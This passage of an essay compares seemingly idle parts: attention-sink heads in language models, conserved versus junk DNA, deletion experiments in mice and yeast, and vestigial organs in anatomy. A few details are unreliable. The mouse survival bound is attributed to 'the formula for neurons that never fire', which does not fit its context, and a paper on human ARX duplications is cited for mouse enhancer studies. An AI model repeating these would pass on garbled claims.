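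Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also an insensitive measure, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still choose it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers replaced the outputs of more than 11% of the heads with random noise of a similar size and lost no more than 0.5% in accuracy on MMLU. This shows that these outputs rarely decide an answer, but not that they contribute nothing. The researchers also tried GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out its working. When they chose heads by output size, they could zero between 16% and 27% of them in three models and keep accuracy within 1% of the original.

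The first token's value can matter even when it is small. Setting it to exactly zero in five consecutive early layers made the Llama models much less accurate. In later layers, the same change did little harm to most models. The first token therefore seems to carry some useful information early on, even though it later serves mainly as a sink.

### Idle on prose, busy on code

An attention head can appear useless if researchers test it on only one kind of text. Guo and colleagues found that one head in Llama 2 7B attended mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but not in computer code from GitHub. Zeroing the head hardly changed the loss on Wikipedia but raised the loss considerably on GitHub.

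A head can be active only under a very narrow condition. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector of any token and the marker has the smallest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

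Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for a more general pattern by running Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 educational web pages. The most heads were inactive on prose and conversation, and the fewest on code, mathematics, lists and citations. The proportion of letters among a page's characters, combined with a score for how likely the page was to be in English, explained 36% of the variation in how many heads were inactive. These results suggest that fluent English leaves more heads inactive, although the researchers propose that it might keep more of them active. A simpler explanation is that some heads specialise in brackets, links or code and are mostly inactive on ordinary prose.

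Heads can also switch between active and inactive during training. In checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, fewer than 0.1% of the heads were inactive before the model had trained on 5 billion tokens. The share peaked at about 55 billion tokens and then generally declined. One head in layer 15 became inactive early and was active again by about 2 trillion tokens. If small values and heavy attention only reinforced each other, a head should rarely recover like this, so the explanation from the simple copying task is probably incomplete for large models.

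### Deleting sink heads for good

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* that these heads can be treated as waste because they serve as dumping grounds for unneeded attention. They scored each head by its average attention to the opening marker on MMLU questions. Removing any one of the highest-scoring heads barely affected MMLU accuracy, while removing a low-scoring head sometimes had a larger effect. High scores were most common in the deeper layers, which other researchers had already found easier to prune.

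They then permanently zeroed the highest-scoring heads, without retraining the models. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma 3 4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3 4B. Choosing heads by the size of their weights, or by weights and activity together, reduced accuracy more.

The results were much worse when the models had to write out an answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B fell from 86.1% to 31.7%, and Gemma 3 4B from 39.2% to 26.3%. The larger Gemma 3 12B fell less, from 71.5% to 66.7%. Sok and colleagues emphasise that their method still beat the alternatives, which matters for pruning. But the heads removed from Qwen3 4B can't have been useless, because the model lost more than half of its correct arithmetic answers without them.

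The difference has two likely explanations. Heads that were idle on multiple-choice questions may have been active while the model worked through a calculation. Alternatively, each deletion may do slight damage at every token, and the errors may build up over a long answer. Results on Llama 3.1 8B offer some evidence for the first explanation. Both groups tested the model on GSM8K and selected heads by attention to the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for each input and could zero 16.8% of them while staying within 1% of the original accuracy. When Sok and colleagues deleted a fixed set at a ratio of 12.5%, accuracy fell from 49.1% to 44.5%. The tests may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this result if different problems need different heads.

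Sok and colleagues call sink heads redundant, but neither study establishes redundancy in the sense that other parts do the same work. A head that is idle on a question does no work there that another head could take over. Whether other heads compensate for a missing one is a separate matter.

### Restarting heads in BLOOM

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, argues that sink heads are capacity that the model failed to use. In four models from the BLOOM family, between 31% and 44% of the heads put most of their attention on the first token. Schallon tried to revive them in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The procedure gave new random values to the weights that compute each head's queries, keys and values, and set its output weights to zero so that it would not disturb the model at first. Schallon then trained the restarted heads with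 almost everything else frozen.

The number of "healthy" heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. But Schallon counts a head as healthy mainly if it gives the first token no more than half of its attention. A head with random weights usually spreads its attention widely, so it could pass that test before any training. The higher count shows that the heads stopped using the first token as a sink, but not whether they became useful.

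Perplexity is a better guide. It is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. After training on ordinary web text, the repaired model's perplexity on other text from the same collection fell from 32.4 to 29.3, but on 12 varied prompts it rose from 21.5 to 29.6. A version trained on a specially chosen collection also did worse on the prompts, and its perplexity on the web text rose to 74.1. Schallon reads this as specialisation, which is plausible. To test whether the revived heads caused the improvement, it would help to give the original heads the same extra training without restarting them, and to ablate the revived heads after training.

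Another experiment makes the improvement harder to interpret. Schallon restarted 18 more heads, 14 of which were already healthy, and perplexity on the training text fell further, from 15.1 to 12.7 at its lowest. Schallon concludes that even the healthy heads had settled into suboptimal patterns. But the model may equally have adapted faster to a small collection of text because more of its weights were trainable. This is more likely given that the perplexity rose above the original model's after about one pass through the data.

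The proposed cause of the collapse doesn't fit Schallon's own figures. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, at a different rate for each head. Schallon says that heads collapse where the penalty is steepest, but the collapsed heads are mostly in the second half of a layer, where the paper's list of rates shows weaker penalties. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.7 for the first head in a layer and 0.39 for the last. A penalty of 70.7 reduces the weight on a distant first token to almost zero, while one of 0.39 reduces it by about a third before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. It seems more likely that heads with weak penalties use the sink because they can still attend to the first token.

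Schallon also trained the collapsed heads without restarting them, and none had revived after 15 passes through the data. This suggests that the collapsed state is hard to leave, at least with a small amount of text. The OLMo 2 head that became active again had far more training in which to recover.

### Staying quiet to keep tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues argue that a model benefits from having so many quiet heads because sinks prevent over-mixing. Each layer of attention mixes information between tokens. With enough layers and a long enough text, this can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them.

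They derive an upper limit on how much a small change in one token can affect another by the last layer. Roughly, they multiply the attention weights along each route from the first token to the second, then add up the products. If every head puts 90% of its attention on a sink, only 10% is left for the other tokens, so a route with three steps between different ordinary tokens contributes at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or a thousandth, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the model. The calculation leaves out the effect of the change on the attention weights themselves, and reducing the upper limit doesn't prove that the actual influence is smaller.

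To measure the actual influence, the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and ran it through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the model when they left out the opening marker. Their theory predicts this, but the model was not trained to run without the marker, so the spread may partly reflect a general malfunction. In a small model that had always seen the marker during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A similar model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink and reached a loss of 2.70. Like the imaginary clock with its second gear, the model trained with the marker had come to depend on a part it could have done without.

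The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with at least 80% of their attention on the first token rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, divided into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on pieces of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks generally became more common as the pieces got longer. But a longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid, so a head with nothing to add would need a sink more often too. All the models reached a similar loss, and none of those trained on long texts lacked sinks.

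Even if over-mixing is a real danger, it is no reason to keep a head that is always idle, because deleting the head prevents it from mixing anything, just as the sink does. Removing the sink token instead forces every idle head to put its attention somewhere else. This is why Sok and colleagues could delete many sink heads with little effect on multiple-choice tests, while removing the opening marker can ruin a model's performance.

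### Giving heads an off switch

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to stay quiet, sinks should disappear once they have one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models in which a gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × σ(xW), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the vector of the current token and W is a set of weights that the model learns. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. The researchers compared several gates in a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

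| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head, depends on the current token | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| The same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Cannot fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last row is the most informative because its gate had almost the same design as the successful one but could never close, and the sinks remained. Sinks largely disappeared only when each head could shut itself off for particular tokens. The low average gate value also shows that the heads still suppressed most of their output, now through the gate. This strongly supports the idea that a sink substitutes for an off switch.

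It also counts against the claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts. On a test of long documents, gated models did slightly better than ordinary ones at 32,000 tokens. After the researchers extended both kinds of model to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. These results are still consistent with the broader idea that models need to limit mixing, because a closed gate limits mixing too.

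Part of the gated model's improvement in perplexity has a source unrelated to sinks, so the improvement alone doesn't establish Schallon's view that sinks waste capacity. Without a gate, the steps that compute a head's values and its final output amount to a single linear operation. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated things. Qiu and colleagues lowered perplexity to 5.847 just by rescaling each head's output to a standard size, which cannot switch a head off. Increasing the number of heads from 32 to 48 helped less, with a perplexity of 5.953, although it added as many weights as the best gate. The model seems to have benefited more from better control of its heads than from extra ones.

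An average gate value of 0.116 could mean that every head contributes little most of the time, or that some heads never contribute anything. Recording each head's gate across many kinds of text would help distinguish these. A head whose gate stayed closed for every kind of text would be a much better candidate for deletion than one that only attends to the first token. The score that Sok and colleagues use would miss such a head, because a gated head can contribute nothing wherever in the text it attends.

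## Conservation between species and deletion of DNA

A stretch of DNA may look idle in the cells and conditions a researcher tests but not in others, just as an attention head may look idle on some texts but not on others. Comparing species avoids much of this problem. If changes to a stretch of DNA harmed an animal's ancestors in any tissue, at any age or in any season, natural selection will have removed many of those changes. The stretch will then differ less between living species than useless DNA does. Geneticists call such DNA constrained.

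### How much change to expect without selection

Two species can share a base simply because it has not had time to change. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 0.627 substitutions (replacements of one base with another) per site separate human and mouse DNA where selection has had no effect. If substitutions fall at random, the chance that a base has had none is e^(−0.627), or 53%. More than half of useless bases would therefore still match, so a single match is weak evidence of purifying selection.

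Adding species makes the evidence much stronger. The Zoonomia project aligned the genomes of 240 placental mammals (Genereux, Serres and colleagues, 2020, *A comparative genomics multitool for scientific discovery and conservation*). The branches of their family tree add up to 16.6 substitutions per site. A useless base therefore had a chance of e^(−16.6), or about 1 in 16 million, of staying the same along every branch, and we would expect only 191 bases in the human genome to be unchanged by chance. *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023) reports 3.6 million.

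These calculations require a neutral baseline, the rate at which DNA changes without selection. Most studies estimate it from ancestral repeats, which are the remains of transposable elements that the species inherited from their common ancestor. Most geneticists think that few of these repeats do anything for the organism. If the repeats have had 0.6 substitutions per site and a nearby stretch has had 0.2, selection has probably removed about two-thirds of the mutations in that stretch.

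### From 2% to 11% of the genome

Estimates of how much human DNA is constrained differ mainly because researchers count different things. Rands and colleagues counted insertions and deletions, while Christmas and colleagues counted substitutions. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate based on genetic differences among living people.

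| Source | What the estimate covers | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Rands and colleagues | DNA constrained in both humans and mice | 2.2% |
| Rands and colleagues | DNA constrained in humans today | 8.2% |
| Christmas and colleagues | Single bases, if 5% of those listed are errors | 3.26% |
| Christmas and colleagues | Single bases, if 20% of those listed are errors | 7.56% |
| Christmas and colleagues | All constrained DNA, including bases nobody can pick out | at least 10.7% |
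| Di and colleagues | Noncoding DNA in which mutations are harmful | 7–9% of noncoding DNA |

In useless DNA, insertions and deletions fall more or less at random, so long stretches without one are rare. Real genomes contain far more of these stretches than a formula based on random placement predicts. For each surplus stretch of x bases, Rands and colleagues count x − 2K bases as constrained, where K is the average distance between insertions or deletions in neutral DNA. The subtraction allows for useless DNA at each end of the stretch that has no insertions or deletions by chance. If K were 50, a stretch of 300 bases would contribute 200 to the total.

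By this count, humans and mice share about 69 million constrained bases, humans and horses 111 million, and dogs and ferrets, which are more closely related, 137 million. Rands and colleagues attribute the pattern to turnover, in which some DNA loses its function over time while other DNA gains one. They model the shared amount as:

shared constrained DNA = a·e^(−b·d)

Here a is the amount of DNA constrained in one species today, d is the number of substitutions per neutral site separating the two species, and b is the rate of turnover. For noncoding DNA, b is 2.48, so only about 21% of the constrained DNA would still be shared at the distance between humans and mice. For coding DNA, b is 0.24, and 86% would still be shared.

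Setting d to zero gives the 8.2%, or 253 million bases. This extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant. Rands and colleagues also admit they may have overestimated turnover, which would make the 8.2% too high. Their margin of error, 7.1% to 9.2%, doesn't account for either problem.

Christmas and colleagues scored each base for conservation and compared the scores with those of ancestral repeats. The genome as a whole has a larger share of high scores than the repeats do, and this excess gives the minimum of 10.7%. But a moderately high score can also arise by chance, so they know roughly how much of this DNA there is but not which bases make up much of it. A strict threshold picks out 101 million bases. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (Sullivan, Meadows and colleagues, 2023) gives these as 3.5%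 of the genome instead of 3.26%, because it divides by the 2.85 billion bases that could be scored instead of the full 3.1 billion.

Half of the 101 million bases have no functional annotation from ENCODE, so comparing species has found signs of function in DNA where tests of activity found none.

The Zoonomia total is about a third higher than the estimate by Rands and colleagues. Comparing more species can reveal weaker constraint, which may explain the difference. But Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, points out that the method did not account for known variation in the mutation rate across regions of about 10 million bases. DNA in a region that mutates slowly could look constrained when it isn't.

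Di and colleagues look for selection within a species rather than by comparing species. Harmful mutations tend to remain rare in a population, so an excess of rare variants in a stretch of DNA suggests that selection is acting on it now. Their baseline is nearby DNA with little biochemical activity. They count a mutation as harmful if it lowers fitness by more than 1 in 100,000. In humans, drift starts to outweigh selection at a disadvantage ten times larger than that, so their 7–9% probably includes some sites that selection can barely preserve.

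All three methods give a total of around a tenth of the genome, far below 80%. This agreement is encouraging because the methods have different weaknesses.

### Useful DNA that is not conserved

Mattick and Dinger argue that conservation is evidence of function but that a lack of conservation shows nothing. They compare DNA to words such as "frère" and "brother", which have the same meaning and a common origin despite their different spellings. Regulatory DNA, which controls genes, can change a great deal and still do the same job. Rands and colleagues cite studies of enhancers active in the hearts of human and mouse embryos. These sequences are only weakly conserved, yet most of the human ones work as expected in a mouse heart.

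For any particular stretch of DNA, Mattick and Dinger are largely right. The 5% of noncoding sites that are most conserved among primates contain only about 17% of the harmful noncoding mutations that Di and colleagues infer in humans, so calling the other 95% junk would dismiss most of the sites where mutations do harm. Di and colleagues also found that about half of the mutations are harmful at sites that are highly conserved among primates but show no conservation across mammals as a whole.

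The Zoonomia researchers examined 15.6 million places where transcription factors attach to human DNA and found that 88% of them were not conserved. Ponting infers that these proteins rarely regulate transcription when they attach to DNA. That may be true, but some of the sites could have gained a function too recently for a comparison of mammals to detect.

It is much harder to argue that most of the genome is functional but changes too fast for anyone to notice its function. Mattick and Dinger suggest that regulatory DNA often changes because the changes help a species adapt. But selection spreads helpful mutations, so such DNA should differ more between species than neutral DNA does. It would look neutral only if, across most of the genome, there were just enough helpful changes to make up for the harmful ones that selection removed. If the functions are recent instead, the selection that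 now maintains them should be detectable in human variation, and Di and colleagues find it in less than a tenth of noncoding DNA.

A more serious objection is that the baseline is circular, because it assumes that ancestral repeats have no function. If selection has slowed change in the repeats, other DNA that changes at the same rate could be functional too.

One reply is that the repeats give nearly the same rate as synonymous sites, the positions in genes where a substitution leaves the protein unchanged. Rands and colleagues obtained similar distances between species from both. Selection is unlikely to have slowed two such different kinds of DNA by the same amount. Synonymous sites aren't an ideal baseline, though. Christmas and colleagues classify as constrained 18.5% of the positions where any base gives the same protein, compared with 74.1% of those where every substitution changes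 it.

The count of insertions and deletions depends less on the repeats, because Rands and colleagues fit the pattern they expect from chance to medium-length gaps between insertions and deletions across the whole genome. Mattick and Dinger consider an earlier version of this method subtly circular too. They have a point, since selection that slowed change equally everywhere would look the same as a lower mutation rate. But selection is rarely that uniform. In genes, whose function we know, positions that tolerate almost any change sit next to positions that tolerate none.

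Mattick and Dinger also point out that geneticists can compare only the repeats they can still recognise. The fastest-changing repeats may have become unrecognisable, which would make the baseline rate too low and hide some constraint. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it should be smaller for closely related species, whose repeats have had less time to change.

### DNA that matters only for its length

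A stretch of DNA might be useful because it keeps two other sequences the right distance apart. Substitutions in it would do no harm, so it would look like junk in a comparison of substitutions, but a large insertion or deletion could be harmful.

Saxena and Baer (2026), in *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, report evidence from the worm *C. elegans* that might support this idea. They studied lines of worms that researchers had bred for about 250 generations from one randomly chosen young worm per generation, which gave selection little chance to remove harmful mutations. Insertions and deletions of more than 30 bases made up about 7.5% of the new mutations in six of these lines, but only 2% to 3% of the differences between four wild strains and the standard worm genome. Selection therefore seems to remove most of them in nature, and Saxena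 and Baer find that it does so even between genes. They suggest that DNA often assumed to be junk may be functional.

But exons, the parts of genes that remain in the finished RNA, take up about 32% of the worm's genome, a far larger share than in ours. With genes packed this closely, a large deletion between them has a good chance of removing a control sequence, whose individual bases also matter. The experiment also found only 40 new insertions and deletions of this size, 11 of them between genes. The results are good evidence that large changes are often harmful in worms, but weak evidence that length itself is the reason. In mammals, the method used by Rands and colleagues should detect a spacer that has to be an exact length, because selection would remove even small insertions and deletions. It could miss a spacer that tolerates small changes, and the obvious way to look for spacers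 of that kind is to delete a lot of DNA.

### Mice without gene deserts

In *Megabase deletions of gene deserts result in viable mice*, Nobrega, Zhu and colleagues (2004) did this with two gene deserts, long regions of the mouse genome that contain no known genes. They deleted a stretch of 1,511,000 bases from one and 845,000 from the other, and bred mice that lacked one of these stretches on both copies of the chromosome.

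The mice seemed normal. They grew, bred and survived as well as their littermates over 25 weeks. The researchers found nothing wrong in 18 blood tests or an examination of their organs. They also measured the activity of nine neighbouring genes in 12 tissues. Only two of the 108 measurements differed, one in the heart and one in the intestine.

The deleted DNA included 1,243 sequences that Nobrega and colleagues considered conserved between humans and mice. Because the animals were healthy, they questioned whether many conserved sequences have a function. But they counted any stretch of more than 100 bases as conserved if it was at least 70% identical. Humans and mice differ by 0.627 substitutions per site. At that distance, useless DNA should still be about 58% identical if all substitutions are equally likely, so some of the 1,243 sequences probably met the threshold by chance. *Dispensability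 of mammalian DNA* (2008) compared rodents with dogs, which are about as distant from each other as humans and mice, and required at least 80% identity before treating most of the matching DNA as constrained.

Even so, the mice must have lost some DNA that selection preserves. If constrained DNA is as common in these deserts as Rands and colleagues estimate for the human genome, the two deletions together removed about 190,000 constrained bases. Nobrega and colleagues thought the mice probably had abnormalities that the tests missed.

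The experiment is fairly good evidence that nothing nearby depended heavily on the length of these deserts. It is weak evidence about whether a cell needs a certain total amount of DNA, because the two deletions together removed only 0.09% of the mouse genome.

### Deleting the most conserved DNA

The deserts contained none of the 481 ultraconserved elements, stretches of at least 200 bases that are identical in humans, mice and rats. Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, deleted four of these elements, each in a separate line of mice. They chose elements that were likely to matter, since all four acted as enhancers in mouse embryos and lay near genes whose loss causes serious defects. One was next to *Arx*, and male mice without that gene die soon after birth.

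All four lines of mice were fertile and appeared healthy. Ahituv and colleagues concluded that DNA can be extremely conserved without having a function essential for survival, but warned that harm might appear outside the laboratory or over more generations. They also found that in one line, two of 102 mice had only one kidney, compared with none of 30 normal littermates. This comparison can't show whether the deletion was responsible, because even if 2% of normal mice lacked a kidney, a sample of 30 would include none of them more than half the time.

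In 2018, Dickel and colleagues published a closer study of mice without ultraconserved enhancers of *Arx*. *Further Delineation of Duplications of ARX Locus Detected in Male Patients* lists the abnormalities found in such mice. Deleting one enhancer changed the density of certain types of neuron in the cortex, while deleting another changed the size and shape of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Mice without a third enhancer grew poorly and weighed less. Deleting the first and third together caused more severe defects than deleting either alone, which may mean that enhancers partly compensate for each other's loss.

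Elnitski and Ovcharenko (2018), in *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned*, treat the idea that mice can do without these enhancers as refuted. The results are compatible with the narrower conclusion that mice can live without them, but the results also show how easily a general health check can miss damage to the brain. Ahituv and colleagues had examined only two males and two females from each line for abnormal tissue.

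Species also lose DNA as they evolve. *Dispensability of mammalian DNA* identified 1.69 million noncoding bases in stretches of at least 100 that are identical in humans, macaques and dogs. Their common ancestor presumably had these stretches, so if mice and rats both lack one, the ancestors of rodents probably lost it. Rodents have lost only 1,447 of these bases (0.09%), compared with about 26% of neutral DNA. This ultraconserved DNA is therefore about 300 times less likely to disappear. The most plausible explanation is that animals without it left fewer descendants, even if they would have looked healthy in a laboratory.

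### How many mice would reveal a 1% loss of fitness?

*Dispensability of mammalian DNA* suggests that a loss of fitness of around 1% could go unnoticed in such experiments. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that 90% of normal mice survive to a certain age, and that a deletion lowers survival by 1%, to 89.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, an experiment needs about this many mice in each group:

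n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the survival rates are p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.891, n is about 18,000. The experiment would need about 36,000 mice in total to test the effect of one deletion on one aspect of fitness.

Nobrega and colleagues tracked the survival of 137 mice for one deletion and 155 for the other. If half of the 137 carried the deletion, survival in that half would have had to fall from 90% to about 72% to give the same chance of detection. They also checked whether embryos were dying before birth. When both parents carry a deletion on one chromosome, a quarter of their young should inherit it from both, which would be 73 of the 292 young in one experiment. A 1% loss before birth would have removed less than one of those 73 mice, while chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about seven.

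Ahituv and colleagues followed 16 mice from each line for 25 weeks, and none died. That result is compatible with a death rate of up to 17%, according to the formula for neurons that never fire.

Selection can act on much smaller differences, down to a disadvantage of about 1 in 10,000 in humans. To detect an effect that small on survival, the experiment would need about 170 million mice in each group, because detecting an effect 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many animals.

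Selection can act on a very small disadvantage because the effect builds up over generations. In a large population, a deletion with a 1% disadvantage would fall from half of all chromosomes to one in a hundred in about 460 generations. With a 0.01% disadvantage, it would take about 46,000 generations, which is still short compared with the 100 million years that separate some of the Zoonomia species. A laboratory can't easily reproduce this by letting a mixed colony breed for years, because in a colony with an effective population size of 100, drift would outweigh any disadvantage smaller than about 1%.

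The healthy mice therefore don't contradict the evidence from conservation, because deletion experiments can rule out only large effects under the conditions tested, while comparing species can reveal tiny effects that lasted for millions of years. If a stretch of DNA shows no sign of selection among related species or living people, and deleting it does no visible harm, the case for calling it junk is much stronger than it would be with only one of these results.

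### Deletions that matter only in some conditions

Testing even millions of mice wouldn't reveal the use of DNA that matters only during a famine or an infection if the mice are well fed and free of disease. Yeast is much easier to test under many conditions. In 2008, Hillenmeyer and colleagues published a study of yeast genes that cells could apparently lose without consequence in a rich growth medium. *Dispensability of mammalian DNA* reports that for nearly all of these genes, deletion had a measurable effect in at least one other environment.

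This is a strong reason not to rely on a single test condition. It is also a reason to doubt that mouse genes are dispensable when deleting them has no measurable effect, which by some estimates is true of up to 20% of them. But the more conditions an experiment includes, the more likely a deletion is to make a difference in one of them by accident. The yeast study also tested only genes, most of which biologists already expected to be useful. To find out how often deleting useless DNA has an effect, researchers would need to run the same tests on stretches of random DNA.

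## Vestigial organs: anatomy and the health of people who lost them

Researchers can't remove an organ from healthy people to see what happens, as they delete DNA from mice and yeast. But surgeons have removed millions of appendixes, and many of the patients have lived for decades afterwards. The appendix is also the best-known example of a vestigial organ. Many people take "vestigial" to mean useless, but biologists have disagreed about that meaning since Darwin.

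### Darwin's rudimentary organs

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin describes rudimentary organs as "bearing the stamp of inutility". Whales have teeth before birth and none as adults. Some beetles have small wings sealed under fused wing cases. Darwin compares such parts to silent letters, which don't affect a word's pronunciation but give a clue to its origin.

The same chapter describes rudimentary organs that are useful. An organ with two purposes may lose the more important one and "remain perfectly efficient for the other". In some plants of the daisy family, the male flowers still have a pistil, the female part. It can't produce seeds, but it brushes pollen out of the surrounding anthers.

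Darwin never quite settled whether a useful organ could count as rudimentary. He wrote that organs "if of use, should not be called rudimentary", according to Darwin Online, which compares the wording of successive editions. In a later edition, he made an exception for useful organs that were probably once more developed. A penguin's wing would then count as rudimentary, since he thought it was probably a reduced wing that had become a fin.

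Modern biologists have mostly kept the exception. In *A critical survey of vestigial structures in the postcranial skeletons*, Senter and Moch (2015) call a structure vestigial if it has lost its major ancestral function, and note that it is usually much smaller than it was. *Vestigial Structures Exist Even Within the Creationist Paradigm* (2010) rejects uselessness as a criterion and gives the hindlimbs of pythons and the wings of cassowaries as examples. On this definition, "vestigial" describes a part's history, and it would do the same for an attention head left over from an earlier stage of training.

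A useless part need not be vestigial either. Werth (2014), in *Vestiges of the natural history of development*, distinguishes between parts left over from evolution and parts left over from an individual's growth in the womb. Men have nipples because embryos of both sexes start from much the same plan, so their nipples don't imply that their male ancestors breastfed their young.

To judge whether an organ was useless, Darwin looked at how much it varied between individuals, as well as whether it had a known use. If an organ no longer matters, natural selection can't remove its variations, so it should differ a lot from one individual to another. Geneticists now apply the same reasoning to DNA, but in both cases useful parts can vary too. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin accepted another researcher's conclusion that the whole outer ear was of no distinct use to people. When later experimenters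 filled the folds of volunteers' ears with moulds, the volunteers could no longer tell how high up a sound was coming from. Their hearing was otherwise good, so a simpler test would probably have missed the effect.

### Eighty-six entries

The longest catalogue of such parts in humans comes from the German anatomist Robert Wiedersheim, who published an expanded edition in 1893. *The Structure of Man*, the English translation of 1895, has 86 entries for organs that have become "wholly or in part functionless". They include the appendix, the tailbone, wisdom teeth and the muscles that move the ears. Many are not organs in the everyday sense, such as a fourth molar that a few people grow and the coat of fine hair that covers a fetus.

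Wiedersheim also gives two lists that are easy to confuse with this one, naming 16 reduced parts that still have clear functions, such as the little toe, and six that have changed or may have changed their function, including the thymus and the thyroid. The three lists have 108 entries in total, although some entries cover several structures. New World Encyclopedia's *Vestigial organ* discusses a later figure of 180, which came up at the 1925 Scopes trial, when Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution. Creationists have since used that figure to argue that nearly all the supposed examples turned out to be useful.

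The anatomist Godfried Roomans checked this by going through the 86 entries for the Swedish sceptics' association VoF, and concluded that 11 have functions, 25 are doubtful or impossible to identify from the old names, and 45 to 50 still count as rudimentary (VoF's *Granskning av kreationisters förnekanden av rudimentära organ*). The association published the review to answer creationists, and some of the judgements are debatable, but Roomans gives a reason for most of them. The palmaris longus, a forearm muscle, is missing in about 15% of people, who have no trouble without it. Hand surgeons use its tendon to repair other tendons.

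The list mistakenly includes the pituitary gland, which controls growth and several other glands, and the pineal gland, which releases a hormone at night. Anatomists of the time knew little about hormones, so they looked for mechanical functions, and neither gland has an obvious one.

Wiedersheim did better with the thyroid because he had evidence from its removal. Its development in the embryo suggested that it was a vestige, but animals without a thyroid had muscle spasms, mental decline and trouble breathing. He concluded that it was very important to body and mind, while admitting that nobody knew what it did. The adrenal glands, which lie above the kidneys, are large in the embryo and relatively smaller later, which suggested decline, but their rich blood supply suggested an important function. We now know that people die without adrenal hormones unless doctors replace them.

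### Can anyone show that an organ is useless?

In 1981, the biologist Steven Scadding argued in the journal *Evolutionary Theory* that vestigial organs are no special evidence for evolution. The usual argument starts from the premise that an organ has no function. Scadding thought nobody could establish this, because failing to find a function may only mean that the search was inadequate. Thomas Huxley had already made a similar point, and the pamphlet *Rudimentary Organs* quotes him as writing that it is "almost impossible to prove that any structure, however rudimentary, is useless".

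Scadding did not reject evolution. TalkOrigins, an online archive that answers creationist arguments, explains that Scadding accepted these organs as evidence for common descent, like other homologous structures. Homologous structures are those that species have inherited from a common ancestor, such as a human arm and a bat's wing. Scadding claimed that uselessness adds nothing to this evidence.

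Bruce Naylor replied in the same journal in 1982 that a vestigial organ need not be useless. The human tailbone anchors muscles of the pelvic floor, but it doesn't help people balance or grip branches. Naylor therefore called it both functional and vestigial. The evidence for evolution is that people have a reduced version of a structure that works as a tail in related animals.

Scadding answered that Naylor had changed the definition, and cited Darwin's "stamp of inutility", Wiedersheim and a medical dictionary. The reply was weak, though not baseless. Wiedersheim's phrase is "wholly or in part functionless", and elsewhere in his book he defines vestigial organs as those that were once more important physiologically than they are now. Both Scadding and Naylor could find support in Darwin, who described some rudimentary organs as useful but wrote in the same pages that such organs are "imperfect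 and useless".

I think Naylor is right about what makes an organ vestigial, and Scadding is right about how hard it is to show that one does nothing. These positions are compatible. If the tailbone is vestigial because of its ancestry and reduced form, it remains vestigial even if we discover a use for it. Showing that an organ is vestigial therefore doesn't show that it is useless, which requires other evidence.

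TalkOrigins also disagrees with Scadding on this second point. It says that a structure has no function in a given environment if its presence has no statistically significant effect on survival or reproduction. Because survival and reproduction can be measured, it treats the absence of an effect as positive evidence that the structure has no function. This works only if the study is large enough, and, as the arithmetic for mice showed, detecting a 1% loss of survival takes tens of thousands of animals.

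Surgeons occasionally remove the tailbone from patients with severe pain there, and Roomans cites a reported success rate of 90%. This suggests that people can manage without a tailbone, but these patients had a painful one, so losing it could help them even if a healthy tailbone were useful. Roomans considers it too early to draw a firm conclusion.

### The hips of whales

Whales descend from mammals that walked on land, and most still have a pair of small pelvic bones. These bones don't connect to the spine or support any legs. For a long time, many textbooks described them as useless remnants that were disappearing.

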